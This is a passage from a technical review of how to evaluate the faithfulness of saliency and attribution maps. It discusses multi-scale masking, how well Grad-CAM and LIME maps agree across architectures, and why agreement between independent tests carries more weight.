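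| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each map is the most faithful by one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its two highest-scoring features are nearly useless without the others. The model is an ordinary one, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

The proof shows that such conflicts can happen, but not how often. *DocXEval* (2026) compares faithfulness measures on models that read documents. Five ranked explanation methods in much the same way, and a sixth agreed with them moderately, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and one other measure had no correlation with the rest. For image classifiers, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reviews studies in which insertion, deletion and two other removal tests ranked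 methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can outperform leading methods on existing measures.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing a criterion that suits the purpose of the explanation and giving reasons for the choice. Their case study is about notices that tell people in the United States why a lender refused them credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the estimated risk by 4, though neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. But correcting either credit history or credit use would help the applicant most, because it removes the full 4. Equal division may assign responsibility fairly, but it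 is less useful to someone looking for an error in their record.

The same reasoning applies to photographs. Someone who wants to know which region is enough for the prediction should give most weight to insertion, while someone studying the effect of changing a few pixels needs a measure that tests fine changes.

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, disagreement between maps is informative only if the methods use the same baseline, path and kind of alteration, and explain the same quantity. Maps from different-sized copies of an image don't meet this condition because their inputs differ.

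### Masking at three sizes

*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, April 2026) combines scales by masking. Its models predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Re Depaolini and Hasson took six pretrained networks, kept their weights fixed, and trained a small additional network on each to predict average authenticity ratings for 1,367 images. They repeated the training ten times for each architecture, with different random starting points and divisions of the data. The best models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.63 with the human ratings, roughly 80 per cent of the maximum that the reliability of the ratings allows.

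The masking method sets a square of pixels to zero, centred on each pixel in turn, and records the fall in the predicted rating. It does this with squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide and averages the three results:

M(i, j) = (1/3) [ Δ₃(i, j) + Δ₁₇(i, j) + Δ₆₅(i, j) ]

This avoids the problems of resizing because the image keeps its size. But the largest square can easily dominate the average. If the three squares lower the rating by 0.1, 0.8 and 6 points, the average is 2.3, with 87 per cent of it coming from the 65-pixel square. That square's part of the map is also smooth whatever the model does, because moving the square by one pixel changes only 65 of the 4,225 pixels it covers.

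For comparison, Re Depaolini and Hasson used Grad-CAM and LIME, which hides random sets of image segments and fits a linear formula to the effects. Both gave stable maps within each architecture. The average correlation between Grad-CAM maps from the ten training runs was 0.99 for four architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. For LIME, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. Because the main networks were fixed, these figures show only that the small added networks learned to use similar features each time.

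Agreement between architectures was much weaker. Average correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM maps and low for LIME maps. They were near zero for the masking maps, except between VGG16 and VGG19, where the correlation was 0.35. On a few images, some masking maps agreed fairly well, with correlations above 0.5.

Part of the disagreement behind the near-zero figures could come from instability in the masking maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson did not measure how stable these maps were within an architecture, because masking every pixel for all 60 models takes hours per image. They used one model per architecture instead. They also note that Grad-CAM's smoothness may raise its agreement scores.

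Trędowicz and colleagues provide the missing comparison with a different method. SEAMS masks from repeated searches on the same network correlated at 0.83 to 0.87, while masks for a small vision transformer and a ConvNeXt correlated at 0.27 to 0.33, a difference too large for unstable searches to explain. Yet the class-probability masks had almost identical deletion scores on the two networks, 0.257 and 0.258, and insertion scores of 0.822 and 0.775. The two networks seem to give similar answers from different parts of the image.

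A map can therefore be coherent, stable and faithful to its model without showing what in a photograph makes it a picture of a dog or makes people find it authentic. Re Depaolini and Hasson call such explanations non-identifiable, meaning that good predictions don't determine a unique explanation. In their study, the VGG models predicted authenticity ratings almost entirely by tracking image quality, and these models' Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable. Weak agreement between architectures is not evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because faithful maps of models that use different evidence should differ.

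Averaging maps over image sizes can hide the same kind of difference within a single network.

### Human judgement

*Poly-CAM* describes looking at the maps as still the gold standard for comparing methods. Inspection by eye would be a poor way to judge combined maps, because people may prefer smoother ones, as the students in Bhusal and colleagues' study did. People can notice that a map marks an absurd region, but they can't see whether the model used that region.

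People may also like a map without making good use of it. Re Depaolini and Hasson cite a 2023 experiment by Boyd and colleagues in which people had to tell real images from fake ones. Showing them class activation maps from an AI system did not change their decisions. The experiment didn't compare smooth maps with rough ones, so it doesn't show whether combined maps would help more. A better study would plant a fault in a model and measure how often people find it with each kind of map.

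### When imperfect tests agree

Imperfect tests can provide good evidence together. Suppose two tests each pick the more faithful of two maps 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 49 per cent of the time and both are wrong 9 per cent, so when they agree, they are right about 84 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 70 per cent of the time when they agree.

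Independence is therefore more important than the number of tests. The five measures that agreed in *DocXEval* mostly work by removing features and recording the score, so a shared bias could account for some of their agreement. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) offers a more independent comparison by turning each explanation into a simple predictor and testing it on new data. Over 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, its rankings of four methods had an average correlation of 0.45 with those from faithfulness correlation and 0.43 with those from infidelity. This agreement is far from perfect but well above chance, even though the measures work very differently.

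Poolpol and colleagues' results also support using several tests. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the top two methods with all four kinds of replacement, so their lead over the other methods doesn't depend on one choice of replacement value.

For combined maps, the most convincing evidence would be agreement between tests with opposite biases. Insertion can favour compact maps where deletion favours scattered ones. Mask overlap rewards spreading importance over an object, while Rao and colleagues' grid with cut connections penalises importance that spreads across a border. If a combined map beat an equally blurred single-size map on all four tests, it would be hard to attribute the advantage to smoothness alone. SESS brought Grad-CAM small gains on both insertion and deletion with a ResNet-50, which is weak evidence of such agreement, but its larger gain in the pointing game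 comes from only one type of test.
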